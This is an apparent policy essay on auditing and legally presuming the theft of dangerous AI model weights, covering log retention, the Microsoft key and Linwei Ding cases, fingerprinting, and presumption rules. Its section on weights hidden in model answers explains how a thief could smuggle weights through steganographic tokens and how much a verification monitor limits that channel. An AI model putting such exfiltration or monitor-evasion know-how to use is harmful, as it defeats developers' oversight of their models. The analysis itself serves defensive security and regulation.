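| 2 September (day 1) | Cancelled access for all but a few named people; blocked outgoing traffic from the weight servers unless someone has approved it | The regulator can order the servers disconnected |
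| 4 September (day 3) | Listed every copy, including those at cloud partners | Inspectors search the developer's and partners' storage |
| 8 September (day 7) | Deleted the spares and put the remaining copies offline, encrypted, with a divided key | The developer hands over or deletes every copy by 15 September |
| 1 October (day 30) | Built two-person approval, approved-software controls and a 10-gigabyte daily egress limit into the system that will run the model | The weights stay offline |
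| 31 October (day 60) | Passed an outside exfiltration test with a dummy file; brought partners up to the same standard | The weights stay offline, and the experts test again after repairs |
| 30 November (day 90) | Obtained an independent assessor's confirmation of SL3 | The weights stay offline, and any temporary permission to run the model ends |

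## What can old access logs show about whether the weights were copied?

That timetable does not affect any copy someone made in the spring. To check for one, the developer has to search its records of the 212 days before 1 September, when it kept the weights under ordinary security. The search can prove a theft, for example by finding a 2-terabyte transfer to a server nobody recognises. If it finds nothing, the developer can never quite rule out a theft, because a thief may have left no trace, or the system may have deleted the trace before anyone looked.

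Auditors rely mainly on logs, the records that computers write automatically. An access log records which account opened a file and when. A flow log records how much data went from one machine to another, but not what the data contained. Login records show when and from where each person signed in.

### Preserving the logs

Most systems delete logs after a fixed period to save space, so the developer should first turn deletion off. It should then copy the remaining logs to storage that the administrators of the weight servers cannot change, since one of them may be the thief. Each day of delay loses another day of logs. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days and stops deleting them on 1 September, the logs reach back to 3 June, and those for the first 122 days of the exposure window are gone. If it had stopped on 12 August, when the first worrying result came in, they would reach back to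 14 May.

Some access will not have been logged. By default, Amazon's cloud service keeps a 90-day record of administrative events, such as creating a storage area or changing who may use it. It does not record who read an individual file unless the customer switches that on and pays for it. RAND's measures for SL2 include logging all sensitive interactions with the weights, so the example developer should have an access log for its main storage, but it may have none for a forgotten backup or a test server.

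An intruder may also have altered the logs. Someone who takes over an administrator's account can often delete the entries about their own visit. A developer can guard against this by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that accepts new entry records but refuses changes. The logging software can also include in each entry a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous one, so that editing or removing an entry creates a detectable mismatch. Neither method protects logs written before the developer adopted it. In those older logs, auditors look for gaps, such as forty minutes without entries from a server that normally writes thousands an hour. An intruder could have deleted the missing entries, or the server could have crashed.

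### How long intruders stay and how long logs last

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery for the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs. BRICKSTORM, a family of malicious software, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. It runs in the memory of network equipment such as routers, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software.

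At least half of the espionage cases were therefore more than 90 days old when somebody found them, so a company that kept logs for only 90 days had already lost the record of how the intruders got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days for this reason. The true figures are probably worse, because Mandiant can measure only discovered intrusions.

Required retention periods for logs vary widely. NERC requires power companies to keep security logs for only 90 days, while the payment card industry requires a year. In its 2021 memorandum M-21-31, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months where staff can search them quickly, and for another 18 months in cheaper storage. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the level of logging the memorandum required. None of the main AI laws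 sets a retention period for records of access to weights.

Thirty months of logs would easily cover the exposure window, and cost is a poor reason not to keep them. If the systems that hold the weights produced 100 gigabytes of logs a day, 30 months of logs would fill about 91 terabytes. Archive storage costs roughly half a cent per gigabyte a month, so storing them all would cost about $450 a month, for a model that earns $500,000 a day. Privacy is a better objection, because these logs record employees' working lives in detail and European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A developer can meet most of this objection by keeping long records only for the systems that hold weights.

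### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It had stolen a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, which let it forge logins. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work on government and company accounts too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

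The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, investigated the case and reported in 2024 that the State Department had discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a more expensive licence. That licence included a log of each time someone opened a message, which customers on cheaper licences did not have.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the automatic record of the crash had contained the key, and that the group had later used an engineer's account to take that record from the company's network. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies. It then failed to find any crash record containing the key, but did not correct its published account until March 2024. By then it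 had examined 46 hypotheses, and the board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

Microsoft learned of the theft because the group had to use the key on Microsoft's own systems. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines gives the developer no such sign, so the logs matter even more. The crash theory also shows why an audit report should make clear which of its conclusions come from records and which are guesses. The theory was plausible and fitted the surviving evidence, and Microsoft left it uncorrected for months after learning that a central part of it had no support.

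### Who had the weights, and why

Once the logs are safe, the auditors list every place that held the weights between February and September. This list is longer than the inventory of copies the developer makes when it starts hardening, because it includes machines that have since been wiped or returned. For example, a rented server may have run the model for one afternoon in April and lost its local logs when an engineer shut it down. The auditors can reconstruct much of the list from deployment records, invoices and certificates for destroyed drives. However thoroughly they examine the places on it, they will miss a copy that an engineer made and never recorded.

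Next the auditors match each access to a person and a reason. Most entries come from programs. If the log contains 300,000 reads of the weight files, perhaps 299,000 come from the software that loads the model onto servers, and the auditors can check those automatically against server start times. People have to explain the other 1,000. Ordinary security does not require people to record their reasons at the time, so the auditors have to ask in September why someone opened a file in March, then compare the answer with calendars, code changes and task lists from that week.

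Access logs are weak evidence when several people share an account, because they record only the account's name. They can also mislead when an intruder uses a stolen login, because they record the intruder's activity under an innocent employee's name, although a sign-in from an unusual place may reveal the intruder. Insiders who need the files for their work are even harder to detect, because they have a good explanation for every access.

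### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Linwei Ding was such an insider. He was a software engineer at Google whose job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files of this material to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google logged such transfers, but Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting the contents into a note-taking program and uploading the notes as PDFs. The uploaded files therefore differed from the files he had opened, which makes it harder to match access logs with transfer logs.

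Google first caught him after he uploaded more files to a second account on 2 December 2023, while in China. A Google investigator questioned him within a week of the upload. He said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. The Wire China reports that on 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had been presenting himself to investors as the head of a start-up. They searched his activity logs and found the earlier uploads, from 2022 and 2023.

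By then the oldest upload was 19 months old and the latest in that series was nearly eight months old. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, the search would have reached back only to 30 September 2023 and missed the whole series. Long retention made the discovery possible, but Google had held the evidence for more than a year without anyone noticing it. Organisations often miss such evidence. Kutscher reports that they found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and outsiders alerted them in the rest.

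Some of Google's records were also false. On three days in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. Google had an automatic alarm for people whose badge and network login were in different places, but according to the indictment, investigators discovered the false scans by watching video of the entrance. An audit in September of events in March might find that the video had already been overwritten.

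The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that Ding had been convicted on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network,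 as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

The government could prove that Ding had copied the files, but it could not convince the judge that he meant to help a state. A developer with equally good logs might learn that an employee took its weights but not who has them now.

### Comparing outgoing traffic with the size of the weights

Ding's thousand documents would hardly show up in a day's traffic at a large company. Weights are much bigger, so copying them is easier to spot. The auditors add up everything that each machine holding the weights sent to each outside address over the whole 212 days, because a thief may have sent a little at a time. They then try to explain every large total, for example as a delivery of the model to a cloud partner. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026)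 shows that compression makes theft faster, so the auditors cannot dismiss a transfer just because it is smaller than the original file.

Stolen weights are easy to spot in the logs of storage servers, because those servers have little reason to send anything out of the company. They are much harder to spot in the logs of servers that answer customers. If those servers send out 4 terabytes of answers a day, a thief who added 2 terabytes of weights over 40 days would have increased the traffic by only 1.25 per cent, and normal demand varies by more than that. A large total for one address would still stand out, because the answers go to many customers, unless the thief had spread the data over many accounts.

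Many developers will not have kept flow logs from the spring, and some equipment records only a sample of the traffic. Bills are a useful substitute. Amazon charges about 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its cloud, so sending out 2 terabytes adds about $180 to the bill. Companies keep their invoices for years, and an intruder on the developer's servers cannot change Amazon's records. Nobody would notice an extra $180 on a bill of several million dollars at the time, but an auditor looking for it might find it in a breakdown by service and hour. Neither bills nor flow logs would show that someone copied the weights onto a drive and carried it out of the building.

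### Weights hidden in the model's answers

A thief who controlled the servers running the model could also hide the weights in its ordinary answers. An accomplice would pose as a customer, ask questions and decode the replies. A flow log would show only customers receiving text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

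Their method relies on how language models choose words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random numbers that it generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same token. If a thief has changed some of the words to carry a message, the repeated calculation will not match them.

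The developer logs every question, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then repeats the calculations for a random selection of these records, using a trusted copy of the model and its software. It calculates the probabilities at every position in the finished answer at once, which is several times faster than generating the answer again.

The match is not always exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, these differences left the next token uncertain at only about 2 per cent of positions. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in those positions. If the verifier accepts any of *A* tokens at a position, the choice can carry at most log₂ *A* bits. With two acceptable tokens at 2 per cent of positions and one everywhere else, the thief could send at most 0.02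 bits per token on average. A thief free to use any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could send about 17 bits per token.

That calculation is simplified, and the measured results were less extreme. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 real users' prompts. About 0.1 per cent of the honest tokens from the largest model wrongly received the highest suspicion score. They therefore added a check on whether each token was among the few that the model ranked as most likely, which leaves a thief only a few choices even where the score is unreliable. On the largest model, a thief could then send less than 0.5 per cent of the information that unchecked answers could carry. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

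The example model is larger but also busier. If it produces a trillion tokens of answers a day, those answers could carry the whole model out in about a day without verification, or in about 190 days with it. Verification therefore gives a security team much more time, but 190 days is still slightly shorter than the 212-day exposure window. Verification also produces false alarms, at a rate that Rinberg and colleagues give as under 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, checking every token would produce 100 million false alarms a day, so a developer would have to check a sample and combine the alarms by customer, server or period. The researchers leave open how best to combine them.

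The main obstacle after a late discovery is that the method needs tamper-proof logs that include the seeds. A developer that had kept such logs since February could recheck the spring's answers in September. A developer with ordinary security probably did not record the seeds and may have promised customers to delete their conversations within weeks. The method also assumes that the thief has not taken over the verification server and has no other way to get data out.

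### Cloud partners and former staff

If a cloud company hosted the model, its logs cover things that the developer's do not, such as access to the machines by the cloud company's own technicians. On the first day, the developer should ask the cloud company to preserve these logs, because it will otherwise keep deleting them while the two companies discuss terms. The cloud company may then refuse to hand over logs that also contain other customers' data, and offer a signed summary instead. The auditors can't check the summary against the logs, and the cloud company has its own reasons for wanting the audit to find no leak.

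After a compressed version of an older Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Even a long search of Mistral's own access logs might have found only an authorised delivery to that customer.

For former staff, the auditors compare each person's departure date with the date the company closed their accounts, and look for unusual downloads in their final weeks. They also examine any returned laptops the company still has, though many companies wipe and reissue laptops within days. Former employees may refuse an interview, and Ding's signed statement showed that a written assurance of deletion is weak evidence on its own. The North Korean cases are a reason to also check that remote workers and contractors were who they claimed to be.

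### Recognising a stolen model elsewhere

The last step is to look for copies of the model outside the developer's control, which can reveal a theft even if the logs are gone. The developer needs a suspicious model to examine, and if that model's weights are available, it can compare them directly with its own. A stolen copy's weights stay close to the original's after some further training, while separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they share a design. The only preparation this comparison requires is keeping a copy of the original weights.

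Such comparisons can still be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and took this as evidence of copying. Huawei denied copying the model. Anyone may download Qwen's weights, so copying them would not have required theft, but a developer accusing a rival of theft on similar evidence could expect a similar denial.

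Often the developer can only send the suspicious model questions and read its answers. The developer may then recognise its own model if it had trained that model in advance to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this technique on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the odd reply survived further training. Generally similar answers are much weaker evidence, because a rival without the weights could have produced them by distillation, which means training its own model on the original model's answers.

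A developer can also hide a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes, in the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues compared three ways to make theft harder, or make it easier to trace, and found watermarks the most promising because they are cheap and reasonably robust. If each recipient's copy has a different watermark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model had a watermark.

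A watermark can identify a stolen copy only if the developer added it before the theft. Finding the copy this way also depends on the thief letting outsiders use it, which an intelligence service has no reason to do.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean audit lowers the probability that the weights were stolen but does not rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that someone copied the example model's weights during the exposure window, and that the auditors would discover 60 per cent of such thefts. Of 1,000 developers in this position, 50 would have lost their weights, and the auditors would discover 30 of the thefts. The other 970 developers would get a clean result, including 20 whose weights had been stolen. The chance of a theft after a clean result is therefore 20 in 970, or about 2.1 per cent.

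If the logs cover only 90 of the 212 days, and a theft was equally likely on each day, the auditors would discover only about 25 per cent of thefts. A clean result would lower the probability of a theft from 5 per cent to about 3.8 per cent. In general, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*), where *p* is the probability before the audit, *c* is the share of the exposure window that the logs cover and *d* is the share of thefts that the auditors would discover with complete logs. The table applies this formula to a developer with 90-day logs, depending on when it stops deleting them.

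| Logs available | Days covered, of 212 | Thefts the auditors would discover | Chance of theft after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 212 | 60% | 2.1% |
| Deletion stopped on 12 August, at the first worrying result | 110 | 31% | 3.5% |
| Deletion stopped on 1 September, when tests confirmed the danger | 90 | 25% | 3.8% |
| Deletion stopped on 6 October, after the risk committee met | 55 | 16% | 4.3% |
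| None | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |

The 60 per cent is an average, and a clean result is most reassuring about less capable thieves, whom auditors are more likely to discover. Suppose that the 5 per cent consists of a 4 per cent chance of theft by a criminal or an employee, which the auditors would discover 70 per cent of the time, and a 1 per cent chance of theft by an intelligence service, which they would discover 20 per cent of the time. After a clean result from complete logs, the first chance falls to about 1.2 per cent but the second only to about 0.8 per cent. Intelligence services' share of the risk therefore rises from a fifth to two fifths.

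A suspicious result also falls short of proof. If one in ten developers that had lost nothing found a suspicious event that nobody could explain, 95 of the 1,000 would have a false alarm, compared with 30 that would discover a real theft. The chance that a developer with such a finding had suffered a theft would be 24 per cent, which is high enough to justify a much more thorough investigation. Who should bear the remaining doubt is a separate legal question.

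The figure of 60 per cent could be measured instead of guessed. Before the audit, a separate team could insert the traces of 20 invented thefts into a copy of the logs and count how many the auditors find. If they find 12, the estimate is 60 per cent, though 20 trials give only a rough estimate. The test covers only thefts that leave traces and use methods the team thought of, so the true rate is probably lower.

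### Who should audit, and who may see the result

The developer's staff know the systems and can start within hours, but their employer wants the audit to find no theft, and one of them may be the thief. An outside security firm has seen more thefts and has less to hide, though it may hesitate to displease the developer if the developer chooses and pays it. A regulator is more independent but probably has few people who can read such logs. A sensible division is for the developer's staff to preserve the logs on the first day, watched by someone without access to the weights, and for an outside firm that the regulator has approved to do the rest of the audit. The firm should report to the developer and the regulator at the same time, and the regulator should be able to examine the original logs.

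The Microsoft case supports outside review. The company corrected its mistaken account of the theft only after the Cyber Safety Review Board repeatedly asked about it. But the board depended on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. An AI regulator would need a legal right to the logs and a review body that stays in place when the government changes.

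Intelligence agencies should also be involved, because they may know things no log contains, such as that a foreign laboratory is running the model. They may not want to tell the developer, since that could expose their source. A regulator whose staff have security clearance could receive the warning and order a deeper search without explaining why.

Developers will worry that an honest report could be used against them in court. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 data breach. Lawyers often respond to this risk by asking investigators to write as little as possible, which leaves the company's engineers and regulators with less to learn from. A 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents keeps the reports that companies submit to the government out of lawsuits and public-records requests, but people can still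 obtain the underlying facts in other ways. An AI law could treat audit reports similarly.

The public has a reasonable claim to know that an audit took place, which dates the logs covered and whether anything remained unexplained. Publishing the full report would be unwise because it would show thieves which systems had no logs and what the auditors can detect. If the auditors find a break-in, other developers and cloud companies need the technical details quickly, since the same intruders may be in their systems. Employees whom the auditors question and clear should stay anonymous, even in the regulator's copy, unless the regulator needs their names for a criminal investigation.

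## Should the law presume that the weights have already leaked?

Even a good audit leaves some doubt, and the law has to decide who bears the risk. The example developer's logs cover only 90 of the 212 days. On the illustrative figures, even if the auditors find nothing, there is a 3.8 per cent chance that someone has a copy. Current laws leave that risk with the public. They require developers to report a theft only when they know of it or have good reason to suspect it, and until then everyone else acts as if the weights were safe.

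A law could instead presume a leak, but this would be useful only if it changed what people did next. Developers already act on doubt about a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Doubt about where the weights are is harder to act on, because such safeguards do not protect against a stolen copy.

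### How strongly to presume

The mildest version of the presumption is a planning assumption: the developer and the government prepare as if someone else had a copy, without deciding whether anyone does. Nobody has to prove anything, so there is little to dispute in court. The developer would send a confidential notice to a government office within days, and the two would then prepare for what the model can do. If the model can help novices make known pathogens, officials can ask companies that make DNA to order to screen more strictly for them, and can check stocks of tests and drugs. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run its own copy on widely used programs and get the flaws fixed before a thief exploits them.

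A stricter option is a rebuttable presumption of exposure, under which the law treats the weights as possibly copied until the developer shows that a leak is unlikely. It would add an outside audit and a damage assessment, which is a study of who might have the weights, what they could do with them and how soon. The statute has to specify how much the developer must show. Otherwise, in a civil case, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the developer only to produce some evidence, and the burden of persuading the court would stay with the party that had it originally. An engineer's statement that nothing looked unusual might then be enough.

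A conclusive presumption treats the weights as leaked whatever the evidence. It could trigger every measure at once, including expensive ones with no end date. It is simple to administer, but it treats careful and careless developers alike, and it allows the argument that there is no need to protect weights the law already treats as leaked. It makes sense mainly for the first few weeks, before any audit could have produced a result, and it is unnecessary once a copy has turned up online.

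A measure that costs *C* and would avert harm worth *B* if the weights have leaked is worth taking whenever the probability of a leak is above *C*/*B*. Suppose that warning the DNA companies and checking medical stocks costs $20 million and would avert $2 billion of harm. The threshold is then 1 per cent. The example developer's probability of a leak is 3.8 per cent, and it would still be 2.1 per cent after a clean audit of complete logs, so the measure is worth taking in both cases. A $200 million measure that averted the same harm would need a probability of 10 per cent, and weak storage alone does not make a leak that likely. If the developer rebuts the presumption of a leak, the expensive measures should therefore end, but the cheap preparations should continue.

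### Health records

American health privacy law presumes a breach when someone acquires, sees, uses or discloses a patient's information in a way the privacy rules forbid. Under the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), the hospital, insurer or contractor responsible can rebut the presumption by demonstrating "a low probability" of compromise, after assessing at least four factors. Before a 2013 amendment introduced the presumption, an organisation had to notify patients only if the incident posed a significant risk of harm to them.

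| Factor in the health rule | Equivalent for weights | The example developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Type and extent of the information, and how easily it identifies a patient | How dangerous the model is, and whether a copy would be complete enough to run | A dangerous model, stored in complete files |
| Who used or received it | Who could have reached the weights | Many engineers and automated programs, and possibly intruders |
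| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Whether logs or traffic totals show a copy leaving | No logs for the first 122 days |
| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | Whether a copy would be useless to a thief | Only if the copy was encrypted throughout |

The developer would struggle with all four factors even if nobody had touched the weights, because the health rule suits a known event much better than it suits weak storage. A hospital that emails a patient list to the wrong address knows that the list has left and roughly who has it. If the hospital had kept the list in an unlocked room for seven months, it would have failed to protect the data, but the breach rule would not require it to notify the patients unless there was some sign that someone had gone in.

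After the misdirected email, the health rule's presumption is probably correct. Weak storage only gives a thief an opportunity, and on the illustrative figures there is a 95 per cent chance that weights kept at SL2 for 212 days have not leaked. An AI law could copy the health rule almost word for word for events such as an unexplained 2-terabyte transfer or a login by someone who had left the company, but it would need a separate justification for presuming a leak from weak storage alone.

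Some details of the health rule would be useful in either case. The rule covers only "unsecured" information, so it exempts data that the organisation has made unreadable to outsiders with an approved method of encryption. An AI law could likewise exempt a backup that had stayed encrypted, with its key stored elsewhere. The rule also treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of staff other than the culprit knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the same test applied to the discovery of a dangerous ability, a company could not delay its duties by postponing a committee meeting.

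### Keys under suspicion

Cryptographic keys, such as the signing key stolen from Microsoft, are like weights in that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* requires the owner to treat a key as compromised and revoke it once its confidentiality "becomes suspect", even without proof of theft. Because replacing a key can be costly, the owner may first suspend it, investigate, and return it to use if the suspicion proves unfounded. Taking weights offline while auditors search the logs is much like suspending a key.

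NIST also limits the damage from thefts that nobody suspects, which it calls the worst kind. It suggests using a private signing key for only one to three years, however safe it seems, because a thief can do less with a key that is replaced sooner. This is closer to the case of weak storage than the health rule is, because it calls for action after a set time even if nobody suspects a theft.

Replacing a key on suspicion of a leak works because the new key largely fixes the problem, and if the suspicion was mistaken, the owner has lost only the cost of the replacement. The comparison supports acting on suspicion for weights too, but it gives little guidance on how much expense a suspicion can justify, because a leak of weights can't be undone.

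NIST also calls for a recovery plan that lists the people to notify, the people who will do the work, and every key. A developer could write a similar plan on the day it first stores a model. If the plan named the government office, the outside auditor and every machine holding a copy, the developer could send its notice within a day of discovering the danger.

### Secret files on the wrong computers

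American rules on classified information cover something closer to the example, called spillage, in which officials sometimes find secret files on computers not approved to hold them. The *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), requires staff to report spillage immediately, isolate the affected systems and preserve the evidence. Until they finish this process, they must treat every affected disk as no less secret than the spilled file.

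That presumption is about the disks, which nobody may reuse or throw away even though nobody has concluded that a spy has the file. A companion instruction from CNSS lists questions for the inquiry, including who had access, which systems the file passed through, where it is now, and whether further inquiry would increase the damage. An AI law could adopt the whole procedure without taking a position on whether a theft had occurred.

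Under a government-wide rule, the possible loss of classified information is enough to start an inquiry. Anyone who knows that such information may have been lost must report it immediately, and the agency must determine the damage to national security.

Companies with classified contracts have similar duties, set out in the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. A contractor must start a preliminary inquiry as soon as it receives a report of a security violation. It must then give specific reasons for its conclusion, even if it concludes that no compromise occurred. It must also report any emergency that leaves its site unable to protect classified material, even if nothing is missing. After a cyber incident, it must let Defense Department staff examine its equipment, but only to find out whether information from the department's programmes left the network and, if so, what it was.

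Unlike in a spill, where someone puts an already secret file in the wrong place, the file in the example stayed where it was and the developer's view of it changed. A Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999) covered that situation. Officials could raise the classification of information only if they could promptly notify all known holders and retrieve it from anyone without clearance for the higher level. If the information had circulated as unclassified, they also had to determine that the government had not lost control of it.

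A presumption of exposure would require the developer to make the same determination. Under the old rule, officials who had lost control of the information could not classify it, because it was no longer secret, but if a developer has lost control of its weights, other people need to start preparing. The old rule also suggests that the developer should start by contacting every known holder, such as cloud partners and customers with early copies, and getting the weights back.

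### Why the developer should bear the doubt

The developer has nearly all the evidence about whether the weights leaked. It knows where they were, who could read them and which logs survive, while a regulator starts with none of this information. The developer also chose how to store the weights and how long to keep the logs. If the law makes the regulator prove a leak, a developer is legally safest when it has no logs.

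American courts sometimes hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer with inadequate time records. The Supreme Court let them prove their hours by reasonable inference and required the employer to disprove the estimate, because the employer had a legal duty to keep the records. Without such a duty, courts are more lenient. Since 2015, federal judges have been able to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

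The example developer deleted its spring logs lawfully, so it can fairly object to any suggestion that it was hiding something. But the public's uncertainty is the same whether or not the developer was at fault, so the law can require precautions without blaming anyone. A law that also required developers to keep logs for a set period would provide better evidence in later cases.

Congress has based a presumption on length of exposure before, in the black lung law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Turner Elkhorn*. Miners often could not prove where their disease had come from. If a miner with black lung had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that the mines had caused it unless the company showed otherwise. The Court required only a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. However, mining is much more likely to have caused a miner's black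 lung than a few months of weak storage is to have led to a theft. A statute that declared the weights stolen would therefore be easier to challenge than one that required the developer to investigate and prepare in case they had been stolen.

### Objections

Developers will object that they cannot prove that no leak occurred. The seriousness of this problem depends on the standard of proof. If a developer had to show that the chance of a leak was below 3 per cent, it would succeed with complete logs but fail with only 90 days of them. If the limit were 1 per cent, it would fail even with complete logs, so the presumption would be impossible to rebut in practice.

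These percentages assume a 5 per cent chance of theft before the audit, and nobody knows the real figure well enough to set a legal threshold. A statute could instead require the developer to search logs, outgoing traffic and bills, interview staff and check returned equipment, and end the presumption if none of this turned up anything unexplained. A developer with no logs from the spring still could not rebut the presumption, so it should lead only to precautions, never to fines, and should eventually expire.

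Regulators may stop taking the notices seriously, since on the same assumption 95 in every 100 would concern weights that nobody had stolen. If 15 companies each sent two a year, the government would receive only 30, of which one or two would involve a real theft, but an official who had seen 20 come to nothing might file the next one unread. Developers can avoid false alarms by reporting only what they know, for example that a model requiring SL3 spent 212 days at SL2 in 40 places, with logs for the last 90 days. Such a notice would be accurate whether or not anyone had stolen the weights, and it would let officials pick out the worst cases.

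Publicity is a more serious problem, because a thief could learn from a public announcement what the model can do, and buyers could learn that a copy might be for sale. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) instructs staff not to confirm the accuracy of classified information that appears in the press, and CNSS requires agencies to protect the details of a spill from disclosure. A government can warn allies without revealing everything. When classified information from a foreign government goes missing, American agencies tell that government about the loss but normally don't describe the security weakness that led to it.

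But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and it keeps the warning from people who could use it, such as hospitals and software maintainers. Under the health rule, an organisation may delay its notices if a law enforcement official states that they would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. A written statement must specify the length of the delay, and an oral one allows a delay of at most 30 days. An AI law could keep notices confidential on similar terms and require an official to renew the secrecy in writing. Officials could meanwhile warn the DNA companies about particular pathogens without mentioning the model.

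### Effects on testing and log-keeping

A developer can avoid the procedure by not finding out that its model is dangerous. Suppose that finding the danger in May would cost the developer $30 million in lost sales and audits, and that it would lose $50 million if someone else revealed the danger in September. If it skips the May test, it pays nothing unless that happens, so testing is cheaper only if the chance of someone else revealing the danger is above 60 per cent ($30 million divided by $50 million).

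A regulator can make the danger more likely to come out by running its own tests or placing evaluators in the company. It can also raise the cost of late discovery by making the burden heavier as the exposure window lengthens. If that cost rose to $100 million, testing in May would pay once the chance of discovery passed 30 per cent. The reasonable-diligence test from the health rule would help too, because it would treat a developer that skipped an obvious test as having known the result. None of these measures will persuade a company to test if it is confident that nobody else will ever look for the danger.

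A presumption that the weights have leaked encourages developers to keep logs only if they can rebut it. Without any presumption, a developer gains little by keeping logs, since they may reveal a theft that it must then report. A conclusive presumption does not change this, because even good logs cannot rebut it. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer has a reason to keep complete logs, since it is freed from further duties if a search of them finds no sign of theft.

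That reward may not be enough. Suppose that failing to rebut the presumption costs a developer $10 million in longer investigations, and that complete logs have a 3 per cent chance of revealing a theft, as in the earlier figures. A developer that cares only about money will keep the logs if it expects a revealed theft to cost it less than about $333 million ($10 million divided by 0.03). If it fears larger lawsuits, it would rather lose the logs and accept the presumption. The law therefore also needs a fixed retention period and a separate, severe penalty for deleting logs after the first worrying test result.

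### A graded rule

A graded burden would require more where a theft was more likely or harder to rule out. The rule below is invented for the running example and doesn't come from any statute or published proposal. Its point values are illustrative. A regulator adds up the points for four facts about the exposure window.

| Fact | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the exposure window | Under 30 days | 30 to 180 days | Over 180 days |
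| Gap between actual and required security | One level | Two levels | Three levels or more |
| Unencrypted copies at any time in the window | 1 to 3 | 4 to 20 | More than 20 |
| Access and traffic logs | Cover the whole window | Cover part of it | None |

With 0 to 2 points, only the planning assumption applies. The developer notifies the government confidentially and helps it prepare, and the regulator needs a specific reason to order an outside audit. With 3 to 5 points, the presumption of exposure applies. The developer must pay for an approved audit and complete the listed searches, and the damage assessment begins if the audit is not finished within 60 days. With 6 to 8 points, the damage assessment begins at once, and the developer must also keep looking for copies of the model elsewhere until the presumption ends.

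| Case | Window | Gap | Copies | Logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 212 days at SL2, SL3 required, 40 copies, 90 days of logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, but with the danger established on 1 May | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The example with 2 copies and complete logs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The example with no logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 days at SL3, SL5 required, 1 copy, complete logs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

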